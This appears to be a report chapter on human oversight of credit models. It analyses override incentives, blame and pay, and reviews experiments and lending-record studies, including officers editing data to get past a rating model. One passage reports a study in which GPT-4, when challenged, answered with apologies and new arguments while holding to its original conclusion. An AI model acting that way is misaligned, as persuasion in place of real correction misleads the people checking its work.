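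Suppose the employee's penalty for a wrong override (b) is 10, because it is recorded under her name. Her reward for a correct override (g) is 1, a brief thank-you, and her penalty for following a bad recommendation (m) is also 1, because everybody else followed it too. She then gains from overriding only if the chance that the model is wrong is above 10/12, or 83%. When that chance is between 17% and 83%, the bank wants her to challenge the model but she has good reason not to, even if she has noticed the problem, understands it and has full authority to act.

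The two thresholds are equal when b/(g + m) equals C/L. For recommended approvals, C/L is 0.2, so the bank would have to cut b from 10 to 0.4 or raise g and m to a total of 50. For recommended refusals, C/L is 5, which b/(g + m) already equals. An underwriter who approves a refused applicant only when she is 83% sure is therefore doing what the bank would want. Blame is a problem when it is out of proportion to the damage, but if the bank abolished it completely, staff would override the AI whenever they had any doubt.

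*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats an earlier argument that an overseer is effective only if she can change the result (causal power), knows enough to judge it (epistemic access), has self-control and wants the right thing (fitting intentions). The European rules on oversight mostly concern the first two. A threshold of 83% undermines fitting intentions, even in somebody who joined the bank meaning to do the job well.

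### When a recommendation shifts the blame

The employee in that calculation cares only about her own blame and credit, which is a harsh assumption. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from someone who shares the organisation's goals, except that a mistake hurts her more if she made it against the recommendation. They suggest two possible reasons. A bad result after an override can bring an audit or a backlash, and people generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, with both measured here against what the recommended choice would have produced.

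Their mathematics applies to the nurse's mortgage. A bank that refuses anyone with more than a 4% chance of default is acting as if a default costs 24 times as much as turning away a good borrower, because 1/(1 + 24) is 4%. Suppose a default would feel twice as bad to the underwriter if she had approved the loan against the model's advice. Her limit then falls to 1/(1 + 48), about 2%. If she concludes from the hospital's letter that the nurse's real risk is 3%, she would refuse a loan that the bank would want approved.

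The bank then loses the information in the letter, which it employs an underwriter to consider. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this extra fear makes people follow recommendations more and never improves results for an organisation whose goals they otherwise share. If the fear is strong and the person has much more information than the algorithm, giving a recommendation can lead to worse results than giving none. McLaughlin and Spiess also expect the fear to matter most in hard cases, where the risk of a mistake is large whatever the person decides.

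They examine letting the algorithm return "don't know" when it is unsure, so that she has no advice to defy. A bank could do this by sending yellow cases to underwriters without a recommended decision. It would need to ensure that managers did not treat the missing recommendation as a refusal, because the remedy works only if neutral cases carry no extra blame.

They also consider a burden that comes with every departure from the model, right or wrong. In a bank this might be a long form and a call to a regional manager. If the burden to the underwriter is k, her threshold in the earlier calculation becomes (b + k)/(b + g + m). Once k is larger than g + m, she follows the model even when she is certain that it is wrong. Banks have good reason to ask for written explanations, but a form that takes an afternoon could deter staff from making the overrides that need the least discussion.

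Some of the best evidence that recommendations change incentives comes from American courts. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Risk scores already existed, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Albright accounted for judges apparently having used the scores in only about 80% of cases before the change. In cases near the cut-off, the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

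Albright thinks the judges may have expected less blame for a bad release if they could point to the recommendation. This is an inference, since she observed only their decisions, but it fits how judges behave when they have more reason to fear blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before competitive partisan elections, judges who were standing became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the vote, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Underwriters at a bank branch that has just had a publicised default may have a similar fear of blame.

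A serious objection to worrying about staff silence is that staff may be bad at overriding. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. For a reviewer who does no better than chance, h equals f, and reviewing recommended approvals pays only if the model is wrong more than 17% of the time. At lower error rates, her silence would save the bank money. A bank should therefore find out how good its reviewers are before it encourages more overrides, and it may gain more from hearing their doubts than from letting each of them act alone.

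### Pay by loan volume

Commission can push staff towards too many overrides. Suppose the underwriter earns v, in the same units as blame, for every loan she approves. When she overrides a refusal, she earns v whether or not she is right, so her threshold falls to (b − v)/(b + g + m). With v at 8, it drops from 83% to 17%. The bank still wants 83%, because a bad loan costs it £5,000 and a lost customer only £1,000.

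When the recommendation is to approve, the commission instead discourages her from overriding it. Refusing the loan costs her v, which raises her threshold to (b + v)/(b + g + m), or 150%. No probability can be that high, so she never challenges an approval. Her total number of overrides may seem adequate, but all of them turn recommended refusals into approvals. US supervisors warned of this pattern in 2011.

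Fear of blame can be useful when a decision-maker's goals differ from her organisation's. McLaughlin and Spiess note that extra reluctance to depart from a recommendation may then improve her decisions. An underwriter on commission who worries about being wrong will approve fewer bad loans than one who doesn't. So a bank that makes it safer to override refusals while still paying by volume could end up worse off. The underwriter may not need an override if she can edit the applicant's income and rerun the model. The algebra gives only the direction of pay's effect, so experiments are needed to measure how strongly it sways real loan officers.

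### Why a doubt stays private

An underwriter has to guess how much blame she would face for objecting, based on what happened to the last person who objected and how her manager reacted. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the management scholar Amy Edmondson studied team members' shared beliefs about this kind of risk in 51 teams at a manufacturer. Teams that felt safer also did more to learn from their work, and that learning accounted for the link between safety and performance. The study shows an association in one company, so a bank can't use it to estimate how many model errors a safer team would catch.

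Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from constant niceness and from team closeness, which can suppress disagreement. In a friendly branch where everybody likes the colleague who commissioned the model, staff may still not feel safe questioning its outputs.

*The Fearless Organization* (Edmondson, 2018) opens with a neonatal nurse who thinks a premature baby needs a medication but does not press the doctor about it. Edmondson attributes her silence to the risk she perceives, not to a timid personality. The underwriter also has a reason to stay quiet, because any harm from speaking up would fall on her, probably this week, while the benefit would go to the bank or to a borrower she may never meet.

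Questioning an output is different from overriding it. If an underwriter asks a colleague to look at a file and her doubt is groundless, the bank loses perhaps £10 of working time. If that £10 replaces C and L stays at £5,000, the bank should want her to ask whenever there is more than a 0.2% chance that the model is wrong, provided the colleague can settle the matter. Few employees would raise doubts that slight. Psychological safety is probably most valuable here, because asking is a cheap way to find out which doubts justify an override.

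Speaking up more is not always better. Edmondson (2021) describes productive and unproductive forms of both voice and silence. An underwriter who stays quiet while she checks the repayment record is being productive, but one who interrupts every meeting to complain about the AI is not. In signal detection terms, psychological safety makes people more willing to report an error but no better at recognising one.

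### Time, shared errors and harm to customers

Both calculations assume that the reviewer has enough time. If she has to hurry and catches only 30% of the 5% model's errors, with the same rate of false overrides, the gain of £74,000 becomes a loss of £1,000. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Such a target lowers h, so the reviewer sees fewer errors. It also gives her more to lose personally from every override, so she has less reason to mention the errors she sees. Both calculations also leave out her wages, which at £5 a case would raise the break-even error rate from 2.6% to about 2.8%.

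The calculations also treat each case separately, although a model's errors often come in groups. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average may catch every error of one kind and none of another. If she has never thought about parental leave, for example, she will keep missing errors that involve it.

When a model repeats the same error across many cases, reporting a doubt about it is more worthwhile. Suppose it would cost £2,000 to test how the model treats parents on leave, and a fault would lose the bank 40 good customers worth £1,000 each. The test is worth running for the bank if the chance of a fault is above 5%. But the underwriter's reward does not grow with the number of customers kept, and the validator who confirms the problem may get much of the credit. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate oversight of single outputs from a systemic layer, where people review results across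 many cases and can retrain or redesign the system.

Finally, L counts only what the bank loses. The EDPS (2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, judges oversight partly by whether it prevents or reduces harm, and much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. With the earlier figures, the bank benefits from an override only when the underwriter is at least 83% sure that the refusal is wrong. If the applicant also loses £9,000 because the house purchase falls through and the deposit is forfeited, the total loss rises from £1,000 to £10,000 and the threshold falls to 33%. An underwriter who is 50% sure would therefore let the refusal stand if she considered only the bank's losses, even though overriding it would reduce the total expected loss. Compensation or a fine can move some of the applicant's loss to the bank, but only if somebody discovers the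 error.

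## Experiments on how professionals respond to a model's advice

Researchers can measure how well professionals use a model's advice by giving it to some, withholding it from others and comparing their decisions. The results of these experiments conflict. Bankers in one European experiment mostly ignored an AI that would have earned them more money, whereas suppliers in another did better when they had more freedom to depart from a machine's credit limits. People who use chatbots often seem to accept wrong answers. Much of the conflict probably arises because the groups knew different things and got different kinds of advice.

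### The European Commission's experiment

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human overseers to limit the harm an AI can do, including discrimination. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers can limit it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the JRC's experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking and 706 in human resources (HR).

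The researchers needed applicants whose behaviour they could observe, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public. For the lending part, each person decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, that would grow to 300 points. They could repay any amount from 0 to 300 points. Economists call this a trust game because nothing forces the borrower to repay. The average repayment was 108 points. For the hiring part, the same people completed as many addition sums as they could in five minutes.

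Next, the researchers trained random forests, machine-learning models that combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" AI used an applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to correct for both biases statistically but could not get satisfactory results for the two together. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the banking model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. For comparison, guessing that nobody was in the top 30% would have been right 70% of the time.

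In the summer of 2023, each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, so a banker could see that the generic AI had marked somebody down for being a woman. Bankers received whatever one of their chosen applicants repaid, €4.40 on average.

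The researchers told participants which AI they had. They warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and assured people with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. They also excluded anyone who failed questions about how the experiment worked, which removed 558 of the 1,512 people who started the banking version. The remaining participants presumably knew what their AI did.

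### How much the AI changed decisions

The hypothesis was that people would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but they followed both equally. They did not follow either one blindly. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The JRC's own news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), could easily give readers the opposite impression, because it reports that people were just as likely to follow either AI but not how rarely they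 did so.

Weak advice can still change who gets a loan. Without an AI, professionals choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike picked the woman about 54% of the time. This preference was small, but slightly larger than the effect of moving up one income category, which raised an applicant's chances by about three percentage points. The fair AI removed this preference, so the reported reduction in gender bias was a reduction in bias against men.

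The generic AI strongly favoured men, and the conference paper reports that people who used it discriminated against women. The detailed results in the full report support a weaker claim, as the generic AI reduced the bias against men on average and reversed it only among male professionals. Either way, warning people that the AI might lead them to discriminate did not stop it from influencing them.

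Without an AI, professionals were about three percentage points less likely to choose an Italian than a similar German, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. German professionals were biased against Italians, and remained so with the fair AI, which ignored nationality. The generic AI made people choose Italians less often. Although it gave nationality much less weight than gender, its grades for nationality influenced choices more clearly. Perhaps people were more alert to a penalty for being a woman than to one for being Italian, but the experiment can't confirm that. The report is also inconsistent about whether German or Italian professionals changed their choices more.

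The experiment also tested whether an accurate and fair AI might help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a banker prefers to lend to men unless a woman would repay at least 20 points more, and a particular woman would repay 10 points more than the man she is competing with. If an accurate AI predicts this, he picks the man every time. Without the AI he has to guess, and sometimes he overestimates her advantage and picks her. In the experiment, personal preferences affected choices about as much with an AI as without one. This is mildly reassuring, but people mostly ignored the AI, so it had little chance to make their discrimination more precise.

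### What the bankers did

The bankers did no better with an AI's advice than without it, but would have done better by following it every time. The figures are points repaid on each 100-point loan.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The bankers earned about as much as they would have by picking applicants at random. They would have earned ten points more per loan by following the generic AI, and almost eight more by following the fair AI. If the same were true of a bank's reviewers, their overrides would be no better than chance, and the calculation in the previous section would be a reason against letting them decide.

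The experiment favours the AI in several ways, so that conclusion would be unfair to bankers. The models graded the same 528 applicants they had learned from, and the researchers kept no separate test group. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that the models might do less well with new people. Banks' models score new people every day, so the AI's ten-point advantage may be smaller in practice.

The researchers also deliberately gave the bankers and the generic AI the same six characteristics, so no banker had extra evidence, such as a letter from a hospital. And a trust game isn't much like a loan. A real borrower signs a contract and has a credit record to protect, and a real underwriter can look at debts and past repayments. Here the bankers had to guess how honest or generous a stranger was from facts such as age and education. The experiment shows that reviewers with no extra information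 can fail to benefit from good advice, but it doesn't show how well the bankers would judge a mortgage application.

The small stakes may have given bankers little reason to study the grades, since ignoring the generic AI lost them only about 43 cents each on average.

The main finding on gender may not apply to lending. Without an AI, bankers did not discriminate significantly by gender, nationality or age, and they gave more weight to income, while HR staff gave it none. The comparison of bias with and without each AI pooled the two professions. Much of the fair AI's effect may therefore have come from hiring decisions, since the bankers showed no clear gender bias for it to remove.

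Bankers reported relying on the AI less than HR staff did, by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. However, reported reliance was not significantly related to how often people followed the AI. They also rated the generic and fair AIs as equally fair, despite the warning. A bank that asks its staff whether they check the AI's output should probably also look at their decisions.

### What the participants asked for

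After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 volunteers and held workshops with seven Italian participants. In the interviews, people generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were reluctant to challenge company guidelines. One German finance professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

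These interviews help explain why a banker might accept a discriminatory recommendation at work, but not the choices in the experiment, where participants had no employer to please and no company policy to follow. The 13 interviewees were volunteers and may also differ from the other 1,398 participants.

Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. One finance professional said staff at her workplace could depart from a recommendation if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and judged her credible. Under that rule, our underwriter would at least know that the hospital's letter counts as a justification. Without guidance, each person has to decide alone whether to trust her own impression over the model's grade.

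They also wanted to know whether their decisions had been right. Participants in the finance workshop suggested comparing past recommendations with later outcomes and learning from the results. This is reasonable, because a banker who never learns how her overrides turned out can't tell whether she is good at them. The bankers in the experiment had no way to discover that the AI was outperforming them.

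Several interviewees distrusted the AI because they thought it judged each characteristic separately, whereas a person could see how an applicant's age, income and education fitted together. They were mistaken, because a random forest can use combinations of characteristics. The explanations were of the simplified kind described earlier and gave each characteristic its own mark. Gaudeul and colleagues had added them to help people understand the AI, but concede that this format encouraged the mistake.

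### Lenders who knew something the model did not

Human judgment did better in an experiment on trade credit, the credit a supplier gives when it lets a business customer pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019; later published in a journal as *Machine plus man*, 2020) worked with Credit2B, a credit information company, and 428 of its clients. The clients were suppliers deciding how much credit to give their customers, who numbered almost 500,000 in total.

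Credit2B used a neural network to predict whether a customer would pay late. It used this prediction to produce a credit score and recommend a credit line, the most the customer should owe. The researchers gave a randomly selected half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommendation, with instructions inviting them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw the same scores and recommendations without a slider.

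The slider led suppliers to increase their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than suppliers without it did. Those with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Their average increase was much larger than their average cut, which suggests that they made many small cuts to offset a few big increases.

Afterwards, customers of the suppliers with a slider improved more in both payment behaviour and credit scores. Sutherland (2021), summarising the published results in *Technology is changing lending*, similarly reports that the adjustments preceded larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

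This pattern makes sense if the suppliers used information that the model lacked. A supplier may know that a small customer has just won a large contract, much as our underwriter knows about the nurse's return to work. When there is plenty of information about a company online, the supplier has less to add. A bank could therefore give staff more discretion over borrowers about whom its model has little data. This would be a useful addition to the German lenders' traffic lights, which select cases by score.

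Suppliers with a slider did worse on credit risk where they faced strong competition for a customer, but they also won more sales orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that they may have accepted more risk to win business, a trade-off the model could not consider because it predicted only late payment. It is therefore hard to call these adjustments mistakes without comparing the profit from the extra sales with the cost of late payment. A bank whose staff earn bonuses on volume has more reason to worry about this trade-off than a supplier that bears its own losses.

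Suppliers without a slider could still depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, not people's decisions with a machine's. It was also short, and one of the researchers, Costello, sat on Credit2B's advisory board. But it involved real credit and people who knew their customers, and the JRC's experiment had neither.

### Bankers who judged each loan before seeing the AI's rating

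In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 experienced bankers at two branches of a German savings bank to assess personal loans as investments for the bank's customers. The researchers knew which borrowers had later defaulted. Each banker assessed ten loans, first alone and then with a risk rating from a neural network trained on more than a million earlier loans. The network predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time.

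The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation on whether to invest, because the researchers wanted them to think about the rating rather than copy a yes or no. Two of each banker's recommendations were picked at random, one from before they saw the AI's rating and one from after, and the banker earned €10 for each that proved correct.

The bankers moved towards the AI's advice but did not simply copy it. Their final risk ratings differed from the AI's by an average of almost one level on a seven-level scale, and their recommendations agreed with the AI's in 70% of cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

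Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice. That is a little strong for a test with 27 people. Based on the reported significance level, the bankers' true performance on these loans could plausibly be anywhere from about eight points worse than the AI's to two points better. The bankers had no information beyond the seven facts the AI used, so an improvement would have been surprising. The experiment can't show whether judging the loan first helped them to resist bad ratings, because every banker did it.

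In the second part of the study, the bank's customers received advice on ten of these loans. Some got the AI's advice, some got advice from a banker working with the AI, and some got that same joint advice under a label that mentioned only the banker. Customers followed the joint advice more than the AI's, especially for risky loans, and followed it about as much when the label left out the AI. They seem to have trusted the human involvement itself rather than expecting a banker and an AI together to be more accurate. The advice helped these customers, but a banker's name could also make bad advice more persuasive. If a bank adds an adviser's name to a model's output, it should make sure the adviser has checked it.

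### Explanations and encouragement to disagree

The German bankers received a rating but no encouragement to question it. Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, tested the effect of such encouragement in a field experiment, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were asked to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In some cases, disagreeing with the AI led to better results for both lenders and borrowers.

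The gain in accuracy could have come from participants examining the applications more closely or simply rejecting more recommendations. The difference matters to a bank because extra suspicion can do harm once the model improves, as calculated in the previous section.

Lu also worked with Zhang on a field experiment to study explanations in microlending (making very small loans). Yang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can improve on an AI when they have suitable information and clear explanations. This is more encouraging than the JRC's experience, where explanations misled some participants about how the AI worked.

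The two results are compatible. An explanation can help a loan officer who has other information to compare it with. If it attributes a poor score to a missed payment, and the file shows that the bank made an error with that payment, she knows what to correct. The JRC's bankers had nothing to check the grades against, so the explanations gave them little more than another way to agree or disagree with the AI.

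### Pay changes what loan officers notice

None of these experiments varied how staff were paid, which the previous section suggested could push overrides in the wrong direction. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) did so with loan officers from commercial banks in India. The officers reviewed real past applications for small-business loans whose outcomes the researchers knew. Without advice from a machine, they rated each application's risk and decided whether to approve it.

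The experiment paid loan officers under different schemes. Some schemes rewarded officers for making loans, while others rewarded them for loans that performed and penalized them for loans that defaulted. Officers with strong rewards for good lending put more effort into screening applications and made more profitable decisions. Paying the rewards later weakened this effect.

Pay also changed how risky the officers thought the loans were. The earlier calculation assumed that an underwriter already had a doubt and that her bonus affected only what she did about it. But if pay changes her assessment of the risk, an underwriter on commission may read the same file as a colleague on a fixed salary and sincerely see nothing wrong, in which case training her to speak up would not help much.

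The weaker effect of delayed pay is a problem for lenders, because a bank may wait years to find out whether a mortgage was good. The bank must either delay any bonus that depends on the result or be able to take it back. The experiment involved no model, so it can't show how strongly pay affects overrides. An underwriter who sees a 7% probability of default might find it harder to persuade herself that a loan is safe, or she might look for reasons to dismiss the number.

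### When the advice comes from a language model

Unlike a credit score, a chatbot can respond to a challenge with arguments for its answer. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025) examined how management consultants tried to check the answers of GPT-4, the language model behind an earlier version of ChatGPT, while working on a business problem. When consultants questioned an answer or pointed out a fault, the model often responded with more persuasion, such as an apology, new arguments or further analysis, while still supporting its original conclusion.

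The study used records of conversations and did not randomly assign consultants to check or accept the model's answers. It can show how the model responded to challenge, but not how many consultants would have reached a better answer by checking in some other way. The consultants were also not bank staff. Even so, the study gives a claims handler a good reason to check a language model's summary against the repair invoice instead of asking the model whether the summary is correct.

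Other people may not check the AI's answers at all. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI assistant, and secretly varied whether its answers were right. Compared with people who worked alone, those with the assistant did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

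Puzzles have a known answer, so this is strong evidence that bad advice can make people perform worse than they would have alone. It is weaker evidence about underwriters, who have professional knowledge, files to consult and more to lose. But a bank can't assume that these differences will protect underwriters from a fluently written mistake, such as the false summary of the nurse's file.

### Why the results differ

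The lending experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Experiment | Who decided | Information the model lacked | What was at stake | Did researchers know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues, banking part | 705 bankers in Germany and Italy | None beyond the generic AI's inputs | €4.40 on average | Yes, each applicant's repayment |
| Yang and colleagues, first part | 27 German bankers | None in the loan data | Up to €20 | Yes, whether each loan had defaulted |
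| Costello and colleagues | 428 suppliers | Their knowledge of customers | Their own credit and sales | Only partly, from later payments |
| Cole, Kanz and Klapper | Loan officers in India | No model involved | Experimental pay, which varied by scheme | Yes, how past loans had performed |

Private information best explains why the suppliers improved on a machine and the two groups of European bankers did not. If a reviewer has the same data as a good model, most of her overrides will add errors. Researchers usually get a clean comparison by giving the person and the model identical inputs, so the experiments that are easiest to score are often unfair to staff. Real files contain letters, phone calls and local knowledge. They also contain irrelevant details and details that can prompt prejudice, so extra information does not guarantee better decisions.

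Effort may partly explain why the JRC's bankers followed too little advice while the puzzle solvers followed too much. A person who accepts a chatbot's solution to a puzzle avoids having to solve it. The JRC's bankers saved almost no effort by following the AI, since choosing the applicant they liked was just as quick. If this is right, a bank should expect staff to scrutinise AI less when it saves them a lot of work, such as by summarising loan files, than when it only shows a score beside a decision they would make anyway. This is a guess from experiments with very different people and tasks, but a bank could test it by planting errors in both kinds of output.

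Researchers also define a right answer in different ways. A default can show that a loan was a bad risk, but no single choice between two applicants could show that a JRC participant was biased, so the researchers had to look for patterns across thousands of choices. A reviewer who sees 12 pairs, or even a few hundred mortgage files, can't see such a pattern in her own work. She may need someone else to tally her decisions to know whether she is correcting the model's bias or adding her own.

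None of these experiments measured whether participants who doubted a model told anyone. They could choose an applicant or change a number without facing a manager who had commissioned the model or a colleague who would have to redo the work.

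## What lending records and interviews show

At one large European bank, loan officers could not override the model's rejections. Some changed the borrower's data and ran the model again. Few people would admit this to an interviewer, but researchers can find it in a lender's records, which also show whether the borrowers repaid.

### Asking the model again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers between May 2008 and June 2010. A statistical model rated each applicant from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest). It used a credit bureau's score, personal details such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and the income, costs, assets and debts that the officer entered. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the software refused the loan. The officer could not add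 a note about the borrower but could edit the figures and request a new rating, and one application was rated 69 times.

The officers had good reason to keep trying. They earned a fee for every loan and a bonus of up to 25% of salary, and neither depended on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week.

The bank's official systems kept only the last set of figures for each application, but a little-used risk management system stored every attempt, and officers generally did not know about it. One of the applications it stored, from 4 May 2009, was for €4,000. The officer first entered existing debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, which produced a rating of 12 when the cut-off was 11. Raising the income to €1,950 did not help. Cutting the debts to €10,000 produced an 11, but the officer rejected the loan and entered debts of €19,000,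 which produced a 12 again. The officer then returned to €10,000 and booked the loan, 13 minutes after the first attempt.

Repeated attempts can be innocent, because people mistype figures and correct them. Berg and colleagues tested this explanation using a policy change. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets alone. Applicants who first scored 12 had passed under the old rule and now failed. The average number of ratings for these applicants rose from 1.93 to 2.76 but barely changed for those who first scored between 1 and 10, a difference that typing errors would not explain.

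The edits also improved the part of the rating based on the borrower's finances but hardly affected the credit bureau's score, which officers could not easily influence. About 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt.

An honest officer could produce some of this pattern by rechecking only the files that fail, because she would find mistakes that hurt the applicant and miss the ones that helped. Repayment is therefore a better test of what officers were doing.

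### What happened to the edited loans

If officers were merely correcting errors, borrowers with the same final rating should have been about equally risky however many attempts it took. At the cut-off, they were not:

| Final rating | Defaults within a year, one or two attempts | Defaults within a year, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14, the cut-off until December 2008 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
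| 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

For applications too far from the cut-off for extra attempts to turn a refusal into a loan, the number of attempts made no significant difference to defaults. Defaults were also more common when officers edited quickly and when they reduced the recorded debts or costs. An officer can leave out a debt but needs a document to support extra income.

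Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default and later changes to it did not, so the edits generally added no useful knowledge, though some officers may have sincerely believed that the model was wrong about a borrower. An underwriter who replaces the nurse's leave income with her contractual salary is also changing an input to get a different result, but she has the hospital's letter as evidence, and a bank that stores both income figures can check her reason.

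Hidden edits also make it harder to challenge the model. A validator with only the final figures would see too many defaults among borrowers rated 11 and might conclude that the model underestimated risk, when the error was in the data. The bank would then recalibrate a model that had been correct.

The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that manipulation cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity. The practice was widespread, and officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. In the journal's summary, Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either avoid skewed incentives or have reliable ways to detect false data.

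Every officer at this bank had an incentive to lend more, so we cannot tell from its records how salaried officers would have behaved. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a lender that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. If a bank still pays for volume, blocking overrides therefore removes the visible part of the problem but leaves officers with the same incentive to lend more.

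### Car loans assigned at random

A bank might respond by taking people out of the decision. The best evidence for doing so comes from American car loans. Loans approved by people are usually hard to compare with loans approved by software, because lenders tend to send the awkward cases to people. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, avoided this problem by studying a lender that randomly assigned applications to underwriters or to an automated system. Apart from chance differences, both received the same mix of applicants, so a consistent difference in results must come from how they handled the applications.

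In an earlier presentation, Jansen and colleagues (2021) describe about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships. Of these applications, 140,000 became loans. The automated loans were 10.2% more profitable, earning about 29% of the money invested rather than 26.4%. They were also 6.8% less likely to default, a difference of 1.6 percentage points in a portfolio where roughly 23% of loans defaulted. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated part of the profit, but the difference was almost the same for the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

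Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse than the software on riskier and more complex loans, where a bank might hope human judgement would help most.

Underwriters also did badly where they had a motive to work around a rule. When a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Lenders compete for these loans in auctions, so a higher rate makes losing the deal more likely. Underwriters favoured risky borrowers just under the limit and charged them less than the automated system did. Within three years, the default rate on loans just under the limit was about eight percentage points lower for automated loans than for the underwriters' loans.

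Commenting on the study, the finance scholar Sasha Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. She asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, the underwriters' poor results on such loans may reflect their pay as much as the limits of their judgement. She also says that data on rejected applicants would help confirm that the assignment was random.

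The experiment is the strongest case against broad human discretion in lending, but the automated system was fairly simple. In an online appendix, Jansen and colleagues explain that it entered each borrower's risk factors into a regression equation, while the underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers with one interest rate each. Some of the extra profit may therefore come from more precise pricing, which a lender could also make available to its underwriters. Borrowers did not obviously benefit, since the automated loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average.

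The underwriters were also making their own decisions under those guidelines, not reviewing the equation's recommendations. Their results are a good reason not to leave the whole decision to people on commission, but much weaker evidence against letting an underwriter object when she has a document the model did not use.

### When loan officers add information

Indarte suggested that algorithms might do worse in small-business lending, where more of the useful information is hard to record on a form. Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied a company that makes such loans in China in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025). According to the study's slides, people made all the decisions until 2020, and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then gave the final decision back to loan officers, who now see the AI's recommendation first.

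Chen and colleagues found that the officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they used more "soft" information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. A discussant of the paper notes that the officers' written comments show which information they used, including a firm's prospects, support from the owner's family, and explanations for lawsuits or cash-flow problems. The finding about soft information fits the trade-credit experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which suppliers improved on the model for customers with little public information.

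Soft information was not assigned to loans at random, though, and officers may have gathered more of it about borrowers who were already easier to judge. The association therefore does not prove that a longer comment leads to a better decision. The comments are still useful because the company can check which kinds of reasons tend to come before good loans.

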